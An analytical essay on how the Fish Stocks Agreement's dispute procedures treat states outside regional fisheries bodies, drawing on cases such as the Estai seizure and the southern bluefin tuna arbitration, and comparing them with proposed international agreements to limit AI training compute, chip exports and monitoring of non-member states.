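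The 56 percent covers only stocks that regional bodies manage, so it excludes squid grounds that no body manages. It also gives a small stock the same weight as a very large one. A stock can be in poor condition because members set the quota too high, because they exceeded it, because outsiders took too much, or because the ocean changed. The figure therefore shows that regional bodies have often failed to protect their stocks, but not how much outsiders contributed.

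The evidence is clearer for one stock, eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna. By 2004 ICCAT had lifted its bluefin bans because it judged that the countries concerned now followed its rules, but the stock was still in trouble. ICCAT's scientists had warned in 2002 that catches of 26,000 tonnes or more were not sustainable in the long term, but the members set the quota at 32,000. Vessels in the Mediterranean, most of them from members' fleets, then took far more than they reported. ICCAT later estimated the unreported catch at 19,400 tonnes in 2006 and 28,600 in 2007. The members eventually cut the quota to 12,900 tonnes for 2011 and tightened inspections and catch documents for their own fleets. The stock then recovered, and by 2023 they could raise the quota to more than 40,000 tonnes.

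## Whether a court can rule against an outsider

When members of a regional body use port bans, import bans and vessel lists against an outsider, they are judging their own dispute. A court could judge it independently, but international courts can rule only against states that have accepted their jurisdiction. Each party to the Agreement accepts jurisdiction in advance under Part VIII by consenting to compulsory dispute settlement, in which one state can start a case against another and obtain a binding decision without asking for consent again.

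### The procedures that Part VIII borrows

Articles 27 and 28 require states to settle disputes peacefully, by negotiation or other means they choose, and to prevent them by giving regional bodies quick and efficient ways to make decisions. If talks fail, Article 30 applies the procedures in Part XV of the Convention, with the necessary changes.

Article 30(1) covers disputes between parties to the Agreement about its meaning or application, even if one or both have not joined the Convention. The United States has never joined the Convention, but it and the other parties to the Agreement can still sue each other over their duties under the Agreement.

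Article 30(2) covers disputes between parties to the Agreement about a regional or global fisheries treaty that both have joined, including disputes over how to conserve the stock. Under some older fisheries treaties, a case can go to court only if every state involved agrees at the time. Article 30(2) appears to remove that veto between states that have joined both the older treaty and the Agreement.

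A state can choose among four forums: ITLOS, the ICJ, an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII of the Convention, or a special tribunal of technical experts under Annex VIII. Its choice under the Convention also applies under the Agreement unless it makes a different one. If both states have chosen the same forum, the case goes there. If their choices differ, or one has made no choice, the case goes to Annex VII arbitration.

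The EU has never chosen a forum for settling disputes, so arbitration applies to it by default. Paasivirta and Bouquet, two European Commission lawyers writing in a personal capacity for ITLOS's twentieth anniversary, say that in 1999 the Commission thought the new Tribunal's first decisions were too inconclusive to justify choosing it. The Commission has kept a "wait and see" attitude since.

A reluctant state cannot avoid a case by choosing a different forum from its opponent, because the dispute then goes to arbitration by default. It also cannot stop the case by staying away. If it refuses to help appoint the five arbitrators, the President of ITLOS makes the remaining appointments, as happened when China boycotted the South China Sea case.

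Suppose Ostland sues Meridia for licensing the *Corvina* to catch jack mackerel. Under Article 30(5), the tribunal would apply the Convention, the Agreement, any relevant regional treaty and generally accepted conservation standards, with the aim of conserving the stock. Meridia never joined the regional treaty, but the tribunal would have to look at the regional body's measures to decide whether Meridia had licensed fishing on a regulated stock, contrary to Article 17(2). If it had, the tribunal could declare a breach, order Meridia to withdraw the licence and award compensation.

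Meridia can use Part VIII too. If the members offered it only 50 tonnes, it could sue one of them under Article 8(3) for applying discriminatory terms of entry. Swan explains that regional bodies have no standing under Part VIII or Part XV, so Meridia would have to sue a state. Nor could the jack mackerel body sue Meridia, so one of its members would have to do so.

Some disputes are mainly about science. If Ostland and Meridia disagree over whether the stock can support a catch of 100,000 tonnes, Article 29 lets them refer the question to an expert panel they set up themselves. The panel must work quickly. Neither state has to agree to a panel or accept its answer.

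A few regional bodies have made expert review compulsory for their members. When Russia objected in 2013 to the South Pacific body's jack mackerel quotas, a review panel found in less than three months that the measure unjustifiably discriminated against Russia. In the western Pacific, a member that voted against a measure, or missed the vote, can seek a review within 30 days, and the measure does not bind it in the meantime. Decisions on how to allocate the catch cannot be reviewed this way. A complete outsider such as Meridia cannot use either panel.

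### Interim orders

A fleet can deplete a stock before a court decides the case, so Article 31(2) lets the court order provisional measures to preserve either side's rights or to prevent damage to the stock. The equivalent article of the Convention refers to "serious harm to the marine environment", so the Agreement seems to set a lower threshold for protecting fish.

Appointing arbitrators can take months. Until they are appointed, either side can ask ITLOS for an interim order if the two sides do not agree on another court within two weeks. ITLOS must be satisfied that the case is urgent and that the arbitrators would, at first sight, have jurisdiction. Under Article 31(3), a party to the Agreement but not the Convention may declare that ITLOS cannot make such an order without its agreement.

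Under Article 7, coastal states and high seas fishing states must make their measures for a shared stock compatible. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, any of them can start a case. While they negotiate, they must try to reach practical temporary arrangements, and if that fails, Article 7(5) lets any of them ask a court for provisional measures. Article 16(2) leads to the same remedy for a pocket of high seas that one state's zone entirely surrounds, such as the centre of the Sea of Okhotsk.

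Serdy (2005), in *The Paradoxical Success of UNCLOS Part XV*, reads Article 7(5) as a procedure that a state could use without bringing a wider lawsuit. If Ostland held its own fleet to 60,000 tonnes and Meridia insisted on taking 30,000 just outside Ostland's zone, a court could set a temporary limit for both. Under Article 7(6), that limit could not prejudice the final outcome. Serdy concedes that judges are not best placed to set catch limits. He expects the procedure to work mainly as a threat, because governments that fear a limit set by a judge have a reason to agree on their own.

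### The protection for coastal waters

Article 32 carries over a large exception from Article 297(3) of the Convention. A coastal State need not submit to binding settlement of disputes about its sovereign rights over fish in its exclusive economic zone. The exception covers its decisions on how much fish may be caught, how much its own fleet can take and which other States receive any surplus.

The exception favours coastal States. Ostland can sue Meridia for overfishing jack mackerel on the high seas, but if Ostland overfishes the same stock inside its own zone, Meridia probably cannot get a binding ruling against it. Swan adds that a coastal State that invokes the exception also limits what a tribunal can decide about the high seas part of the dispute. Tribunals do not always apply the exception. In Ukraine's case against Russia over the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, the arbitrators found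 its conditions unmet because the two States disputed whose zone it was.

Paasivirta and Bouquet suggest that a coastal State may lose this protection if it starts the case itself, since it has chosen to put its rights before a tribunal. They also point to compulsory conciliation. If a coastal State has "manifestly failed" to keep fishing from seriously endangering stocks in its zone, another state can bring it before a conciliation commission without its consent. The commission's report is not binding, and states have hardly used the procedure.

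### Which outsiders a state can sue

The table uses the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission as its example and applies when the state bringing the case has accepted the same treaties as its opponent.

| Position | Example | Suit over the Agreement, Article 30(1) | Suit over the commission's treaty, Article 30(2) | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party and member | Japan | Yes | Yes | The Convention; the commission's own treaty |
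| Party, but non-member | Panama | Yes | No | The Convention |
| Non-party, but member | China | No | No | The Convention; the commission's own treaty |
| Neither, but party to the Convention | Malaysia | No | No | The Convention |
| Outside all three | Türkiye | No | No | Only with its consent |

A state that is party to the Agreement can therefore face a binding judgment even if it never joined the regional body. Panama has not joined the commission's treaty and so could not be sued for breaching it, but another party to the Agreement could argue that Panama had broken its duty under Article 17(2) not to license fishing on a regulated stock.

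Article 30(2) applies only between parties to the Agreement, so it does not bind a regional treaty member, such as China, that has stayed outside the Agreement. Serdy explains that newer regional treaties therefore incorporate Part VIII for all their members, whether or not they have accepted the Agreement or the Convention. The western Pacific and southeast Atlantic treaties both do this. Taiwan cannot be a State Party, so the western Pacific treaty sends disputes involving it to binding arbitration under separate rules.

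Calder, the invented state that licensed six trawlers without accepting the Agreement, is in the same position as Malaysia. A tribunal would have no jurisdiction over a claim that Calder had breached Article 8(4) or Article 17(2) of the Agreement, so Ostland could sue Calder only under the Convention's general duty to cooperate.

If Calder had accepted neither treaty, Ostland could not sue it under either without its consent. Customary duties would still bind Calder, but they do not give a court power to enforce them.

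A state outside the Agreement may still have consented to a court's jurisdiction in another way. Peru has accepted neither treaty, but it belongs to the South Pacific fisheries body, whose treaty applies the Agreement's dispute procedures to all members. States can also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction by a general declaration, as Peru has done. Such declarations often contain exceptions, and one such exception decided the best-known fisheries case of the 1990s, Spain v. Canada.

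### Canada's arrest of the *Estai*

On 9 March 1995 Canadian patrol vessels seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 nautical miles off Newfoundland, where it was fishing for Greenland halibut. Canada and the European Community, which acted for Spain, both belonged to the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO). Under NAFO's rules, a member that objected to a quota was not bound by it. The Community had objected to its halibut quota, so it was effectively an outsider for that stock.

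Spain sued Canada in the ICJ on 28 March, arguing that Canada had no jurisdiction over a Spanish ship on the high seas. Part XV was unavailable because Canada did not ratify the Convention until 2003. Spain relied instead on the two states' general declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction.

Canada had prepared for such a suit by amending its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. On 10 May 1994, the day it introduced the legislation under which it later seized the *Estai*, it excluded disputes over its conservation measures against vessels in NAFO's area. In December 1998, more than three and a half years after Spain sued, the ICJ held by 12 votes to 5 that the exclusion covered the case.

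Canada and the Community had settled the fishing dispute long before the judges heard argument on jurisdiction, and the arrest and settlement had already changed the fishery. Canada released the *Estai* on bond within days. In April 1995 the Community accepted observers on all its vessels in the area and received a larger share of the halibut. NAFO extended the observer scheme to all its members that September.

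Serdy thinks Canada missed an opportunity by avoiding the court, because the law was ready to develop in Canada's favor. That may be true, but Canada would have had to defend an arrest on the high seas that no treaty then allowed. If Canada seized an EU vessel in the same way today, the EU could probably start arbitration under Part VIII, since both are now parties.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Australia, New Zealand and Japan managed southern bluefin tuna under a 1993 convention but could not agree on a new total quota. In 1998 and 1999, on top of its national quota, Japan ran an experimental fishing programme, which it defended as research into the size of the stock. Japan caught 1,464 tonnes under the programme in the first year and 2,198 in the second.

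On 15 July 1999 Australia and New Zealand each began arbitration against Japan, arguing that it had breached Article 64 and Articles 116 to 119 of the Convention. None of the three had chosen a forum, so the dispute went to Annex VII arbitration by default, as ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999) records. Australia and New Zealand gave Japan two weeks to agree to interim limits, then asked ITLOS on 30 July to impose them.

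Japan replied that the dispute concerned the 1993 convention, not the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that Australia and New Zealand had not negotiated in good faith. If ITLOS disagreed, Japan wanted it to order six more months of talks, followed by a referral to independent scientists. According to InforMEA, ITLOS decided that the 1993 convention did not prevent the two countries from relying on the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

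The Tribunal issued its order on 27 August, four weeks after the request. All three states had to keep to the quotas they had last agreed, and Japan had to count its 1999 experimental catch against its quota. According to Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*, this barred further experimental fishing beyond existing quotas until the case ended. The Tribunal could not settle the scientific argument, but told the states to act with "prudence and caution". Goettsche-Wanli, who worked on the law of the sea at the UN, sees this as an early form of the precautionary approach.

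The interim order lasted less than a year. On 4 August 2000 the five arbitrators held, by four votes to one, that they had no jurisdiction, and revoked the order. They agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the dispute arose under both conventions. But under Article 281 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the dispute procedures in Part XV do not apply where states have agreed on their own means of settlement and their agreement excludes any further procedure. The 1993 convention allowed a case to go to court or arbitration only if all sides consented. It did not expressly exclude Part XV, but the majority inferred the exclusion from the requirement of consent.

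Sir Kenneth Keith, the dissenting arbitrator, thought a tribunal should find that states have given up compulsory procedures only if they said so clearly. In 2015 the South China Sea tribunal agreed with him, requiring a clear statement of exclusion. The dissent is more persuasive because negotiators write "with the consent of all parties" into many treaties to describe one way of reaching a court, and they may not mean to rule out the others. But the 2015 ruling does not overturn the earlier award, because arbitral tribunals do not bind one another.

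The disagreement matters for Part VIII. The arbitrators expected the Agreement to remove much of the difficulty once it was in force between the states concerned, and Serdy, following the American lawyer Bernard Oxman, expects the award to lose its effect as more states join the Agreement. All three governments are now parties, so a repeat of the dispute would fall under Article 30(2). But Part VIII incorporates all of Part XV, including Article 281, so a defendant could raise Japan's objection again. The claimant could answer that Article 30(2) would achieve very little if it did not cover disputes under regional treaties with consent clauses.

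The effect on the stock was small. By the time of the award, Japan had reduced its catch by 711 tonnes to make up for the experimental fishing. In the settlement of May 2001, Australia and New Zealand let it catch 356 of those tonnes after all. The net reduction was 355 tonnes, less than a tenth of the 3,662 tonnes in dispute. Serdy had the impression at the time that senior officials had come to see the case as a political embarrassment.

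He nevertheless thinks the litigation helped. Japan offered during the case to limit its experimental catch to 1,500 tonnes, and the arbitrators strongly hinted that a scientific disagreement can also be a legal dispute that a tribunal may decide. Both are gains, but a court can only restrain fishing that someone has complained about, and Japan's catches above its ordinary quota became known only years after the lawsuit.

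### Swordfish in the southeast Pacific

Chile limited its own swordfish catch and closed its ports to foreign vessels that fished the same stock on the high seas. Spanish vessels needed those ports to unload or transship their fish. In April 2000 the European Community challenged the closure at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a restriction on trade and the transit of goods.

Chile responded with a claim under the Convention that the Community had failed to conserve the stock. The Community replied that Chile was trying to apply its own rules on the high seas. Arbitration was the default, but the two sides agreed to use a special chamber of ITLOS, which they set up in December 2000.

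Neither case reached a decision. An interim deal in 2001 gave a few Community vessels access to Chilean ports, and the two sides suspended both cases while they kept talking. In a 2008 understanding, each side agreed to cap its swordfish fishing, and Chile opened named ports to vessels fishing the stock. They ended the ITLOS case in December 2009 and the WTO case in 2010, about ten years after the dispute reached court.

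Delay suited both sides because Chile avoided a trade ruling against its port closure and the Community avoided a ruling on how far its vessels had to conserve the stock. Because the cases were still pending, either could revive its claim if the other abandoned the truce.

### The Faroe Islands herring dispute

The Faroe Islands, which belong to Denmark but not to the EU, shared Atlanto-Scandian herring with Norway, Iceland, Russia and the EU. After the five failed to agree on quotas for 2013, the Faroes roughly tripled their share. That August, the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and restricted the use of its ports.

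Denmark, on behalf of the Faroes, brought an Annex VII arbitration and then a WTO complaint. The arbitration relied on one narrow duty in Article 63(1) of the Convention, which requires coastal States sharing a stock to "seek to agree" on measures to conserve it. Paasivirta and Bouquet observe that this confined the case to how the EU had behaved in the talks. The EU's real concern was overfishing, which a tribunal might have been unable to examine because most of the stock lay in coastal waters.

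The dispute ended within about a year. The Faroes set a much lower catch limit for 2014, the EU lifted its measures in August, and both cases closed in September. The Faroes had sued to have the trade measures removed, but the EU removed them only after the Faroes cut their catch. The lawsuits' contribution is hard to judge because the import ban was costing the Faroes money throughout.

These outcomes fit a wider pattern. Chang finds in *Achieving Sustainable Marine Fisheries* that most cases decided under the Convention have concerned fishing, but the rulings deal mainly with procedure and rarely resolve the substance. No court has yet decided what a high seas fishing state must do to meet its duty to cooperate.

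### Why Part VIII has gone unused

None of the four disputes went to court under Part VIII. Three began before the Agreement entered into force in 2001, and in the fourth the Faroes relied on the Convention. No state appears to have brought a case under Part VIII. ITLOS lists the Agreement among the treaties that give it jurisdiction, but Swan's guide, which goes through Part VIII article by article, cites no case that had used it by November 2024.

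Serdy argues that disuse of Part XV can be a sign of success. A state that knows it may have to answer to a tribunal has a reason to comply, much as a credible army can keep the peace without fighting. By 2005 Part XV had produced 13 cases in almost as many years, while WTO members had brought 324 disputes in ten. Serdy thinks the WTO figure suggests frequent violations and is nothing to be proud of. He admits he cannot prove Part XV prevents disputes.

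The threat of a lawsuit probably deters some governments, but the EU's yellow cards suggest that it has a limited effect. By mid-2017 the European Commission had issued 24 of these warnings. Belize, Guinea and Panama were parties to the Agreement when they received theirs, so they could already be sued under Part VIII, yet they still did not control their vessels to the Commission's satisfaction. The cards also suggest a simpler explanation for the lack of cases. The Commission could threaten a country's fish exports on its own authority, and had withdrawn 10 of the 24 warnings without going further.

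Cost matters most to small states. Parties to an arbitration pay the arbitrators as well as their own lawyers, though ITLOS charges its member states nothing extra for a case and the Agreement's assistance fund can cover some costs. A state that wins may also gain very little. In 2002 Russia sued Australia for the release of the *Volga*, a toothfish vessel, and ITLOS reduced the bond that Australia had demanded. The owners still would not pay it, and the ship was still in Fremantle three years after its capture. The ruling also stopped Australia from using bonds to make owners reveal who they were.

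The EU, Japan and the United States could afford to sue, so diplomacy better explains why they have not. Governments dislike letting judges they do not control decide a policy, and Serdy adds that suing amounts to admitting that their diplomats have failed. They also need the defendant's cooperation on other stocks. According to Paasivirta and Bouquet, the EU's agreements to fish in other countries' waters usually do not provide for going to court, because a side that is unhappy with the bargain can suspend or end it.

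Fear of precedent may matter just as much to members of regional bodies. If Ostland sued Meridia, Meridia could defend itself by attacking the 50-tonne quota, and the tribunal might then decide how much weight past catches deserve under Article 11. Members that hold most of the catch could lose far more from that ruling than from one trawler's fishing. Governments rarely state such a motive publicly, so the evidence is indirect. Japan, for example, was uncomfortable after the tuna award even though it had won on jurisdiction, because its fisheries officials now had to expect legal scrutiny of decisions they had treated as technical.

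A lawsuit is also poorly suited to vessels that can easily change flags, which cause much of the trouble. If the owner reflagged the *Corvina* to a state outside both treaties the day Ostland sued, Ostland might win compensation from Meridia years later without stopping the fishing. Litigation is more useful against a government that wants its own fleet to fish, as Japan and the Faroes did, because that government cannot simply disown the vessels.

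### Advisory opinions as a way round missing consent

An advisory opinion binds no one, so a court can use one to give its view of non-parties' duties without their consent, as ITLOS did in 2015 and 2024.

The full Tribunal's power to give advisory opinions remains controversial. The Convention expressly provides for them only from the ITLOS chamber that deals with seabed mining. For everything else, the full Tribunal relies on a rule it wrote itself and on a clause in its statute that extends its jurisdiction to "all matters" that another agreement refers to it. Paasivirta and Bouquet find this reading of the statute possible but thinly reasoned. EU governments were so divided over it in the 2015 proceedings that the Commission, speaking for the EU, avoided the question.

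Critics reasonably worry that states could use advisory opinions to obtain judgments they could not get through a lawsuit. Very few states are needed to request one. The small island states' group that obtained the 2024 opinion was able to ask for it under a treaty that Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed in 2021. Two members of the jack mackerel body could sign a similar treaty and ask what the Convention requires of states that fish a regulated stock without joining the body. Paasivirta and Bouquet would accept such opinions on specific regional questions if the Tribunal exercises its power carefully. They warn that governments rejecting its jurisdiction may stop taking part, which would give its opinions less weight.

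An opinion can still have practical effects. The European Commission cited the 2015 opinion when it proposed tighter control of EU vessels that buy licences directly from coastal States. A later court can also rely on an opinion, as one did in the dispute over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain had refused to let the ICJ decide a case about the islands, but the UN General Assembly asked for an opinion, and in 2019 the ICJ found Britain's continued administration of them unlawful. Two years later a special chamber of ITLOS relied on that opinion to treat Mauritius as the sovereign in a boundary case against the Maldives, although Britain was not a party to that case and had never consented to either ruling.

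Ostland could use an opinion against Calder in the same way. If ITLOS advised that the Convention forbids a state from licensing fishing on a regulated stock while ignoring the regional body, Ostland could cite the opinion when it closed its ports to the six trawlers, and again if it sued Calder under the Convention. If Calder had accepted neither treaty, Ostland could use the opinion only to support its diplomacy and port measures. Asking for an opinion would also be risky for the members, because ITLOS might advise that a state that sets its own defensible catch limit may fish outside their quota.

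## How proposed AI training agreements treat states that stay outside

Governments have not agreed on a treaty to limit AI training, but researchers have proposed several, and one group has drafted a full text. As with a fisheries treaty, a state could decline to join, and no court could then rule against it without its consent. The proposals are therefore designed to put states that stay outside at a disadvantage, or to keep them from training powerful systems at all.

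### Training runs and thresholds

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large dataset, and post-training, which refines the model afterwards. The paper's four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

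Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training threshold can limit either this number or what the trained system can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors can estimate compute before a run begins from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. They can measure capabilities only by testing a system that already exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do.

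A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets a technical body change the thresholds.

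Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but may continue training. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below this threshold based on its capabilities.

| Threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence |
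|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10²² | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| MIRI draft, post-training limit | 10²³ | Members ban larger post-training runs |
| MIRI draft, strict limit | 10²⁴ | Members ban larger training runs |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers take on extra safety duties |

The MIRI draft would ban training at a tenth of the compute threshold at which EU law adds duties. Few other governments have set a numerical threshold. Of the twenty jurisdictions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, only the EU and South Korea combine a legal definition of general-purpose AI models with a numerical threshold.

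### What governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, but they did not agree to limit it. According to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the new dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's State Council used nearly the same wording but kept the term AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

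Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other. Such an agreement would set a threshold for reporting accidents but would not limit what either country could train. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

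US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had begun by November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and did not mention a limit on training.

No binding international limit on AI training appears to exist. Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and places no duties on other governments. AP reported that the companies would police themselves. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no training threshold.

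Scher and colleagues sketch six hypothetical stages towards their agreement. The second includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials, and the third includes negotiations on a training ban.

### From certifying countries to a draft treaty

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an early plan for outside states in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify countries, not individual companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. States could refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

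*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group built around the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits and prevent non-members from undercutting them.

The proposals that followed in 2025 relied more on controlling chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. The MIRI draft, from November 2025, instead begins with an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would form its Executive Council and then try to bring in all other states.

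Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without holding others back, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These 2025 estimates are rough, but they suggest that an outsider could defeat the agreement long before it had lasted the decades it might need to.

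None of these authors used sea fisheries as a model. Trager and colleagues drew on international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime, and O'Keefe mainly on nuclear agreements. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article of their draft, most often from arms control and never from fisheries law. A comparison with the Fish Stocks Agreement therefore goes beyond what any of them argue.

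### Benefits for members only

O'Keefe would reward states for joining. Countries that gain most from advanced AI would have to help other members, especially poorer ones, for instance with cash, computing capacity or subsidized access to models. He notes that some in the Global South feel that earlier benefit-sharing programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, have fallen short of their aims. He wants the likely recipients to lead in deciding what the benefits should be.

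A state could join, collect chips and model weights (a model's trained parameters), and then leave. O'Keefe accepts that this could destabilize the group. He says benefits must be generous yet "robust to their defection", but does not say how to design such benefits. Access to a model that runs on another member's computers would meet this requirement better than a gift of chips, because the other member could end the access.

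The MIRI draft's withdrawal rules are meant to address the same risk. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This duty has a sound legal basis, since the state would have accepted it when joining and would still be a party while carrying it out. Enforcement is harder, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

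Membership under the MIRI draft also brings limited influence. If Calder joined, it could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. But it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country could refuse. Calder would also have no vote on amendments, because these take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as a way to change rules quickly and leave room to add members. Speed is an advantage in a fast-moving field, but a government that expects two rivals to control its research may decide that access to chips is not enough reason to join.

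### Denying chips and cloud services

If Calder stayed outside, the MIRI draft would cut off its supply of new AI chips. Under Article VI(4), any sale of AI chips or the equipment to make them to a non-party "has a presumption of denial". Article VI(5) also bars members from selling other advanced chips to non-parties unless the technical body authorizes and tracks the sale. The draft counts chips made with a 28-nanometre or newer process as advanced, so this rule would cover many chips for phones and cars.

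Article I would also allow only members to have potentially dangerous AI chips, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members can agree not to sell such chips to non-members, but under the third-state rule they cannot take away Calder's right to own the chips it already has.

Calder could use cloud services to train a model on computers in another country without importing chips. O'Keefe would extend export controls to large amounts of cloud computing. The MIRI draft lets outsiders keep renting chips, because members would already monitor those chips for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues add that members could ban these rentals if necessary.

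Chip denial depends on the chip industry being very concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. Taiwan could not easily join the agreement as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities through an agreement with the United States.

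China could escape this control by building its own chip industry. O'Keefe acknowledges the problem and leaves open whether non-democracies could join his group. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by making China a founding member, which is the stronger answer if China agrees. If China stays outside, export controls can slow it down but may also lead it to replace foreign suppliers sooner.

O'Keefe also concedes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so denying chips to an outsider takes away much more than its ability to build dangerous systems. He proposes compensating members through shared benefits, which does not help a state that stays out.

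The United States has already tried to control chip sales worldwide without a treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one rule divided countries into close allies that faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes that could not buy the chips, and a large group in between. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A government that relies on such a rule for chips or for an advantage over a rival could therefore lose either after a US election.

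### Trade restrictions and sanctions

Trager and colleagues would extend the pressure to goods that are not AI products. For example, if Calder had no certificate, importing countries could refuse furniture that its factories had designed with AI. This would threaten much more of Calder's income than a ban on selling AI models. But customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a chair whether AI helped design it. And as more companies use AI, the rule could come to cover almost everything a country sells.

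The measures in Article XII of the MIRI draft are more conventional. They include trade restrictions, economic sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members should normally try these before using force, but may skip them in an emergency.

North Korea is again the main reason for doubt. Scher and colleagues reply that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, because few governments could withstand losing access to both countries. They are probably right about small economies that depend on trade. But a government that believed superintelligence would make it dominant might accept years of sanctions, as North Korea did, and would need to hold out only until its system was ready.

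### Watching states that have not joined

The MIRI agreement would require members, but not non-members such as Calder, to declare their large chip clusters and admit inspectors. The Executive Council could ask Calder for information, but only members would have to comply with a demand to inspect a site within 24 hours.

Members would therefore have to watch Calder from outside, using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Under Article X, they are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. They would also offer asylum to people who report such work, including researchers from states outside the agreement.

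Whether this would be enough depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The other times below assume larger clusters run just as efficiently. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard a cluster of each size is to find.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
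|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | About 2 years | Probably challenging |

A cluster that intelligence services might miss could therefore pass the strict limit in less than two weeks. These judgments are about searches in which the country's own authorities help, through sales records, compulsory reporting and police investigations. Calder's government could refuse all of these. However, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately cautious, and a project far above it would be easier to notice because it would need many more chips or much more time.

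The draft does not require members to spy. Scher and colleagues say such a duty would be unprecedented and probably unnecessary, because any state able to watch for superintelligence would already want to for its own safety. This argument is convincing for the United States and China, but smaller members could leave the work to them and would then have to trust American or Chinese claims about what Calder was doing.

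### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers can restrain one another without a treaty. It calls this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate others through AI, or risks losing control of its system, rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and each state holds back because it expects this.

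The possible attacks escalate. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. After that it could openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. The approach does not distinguish members from outsiders, because there is nothing to join. It also sets no compute limit, since a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk.

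Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. They add that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They rely on keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable than major powers.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, but warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten, and the situation could become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it.

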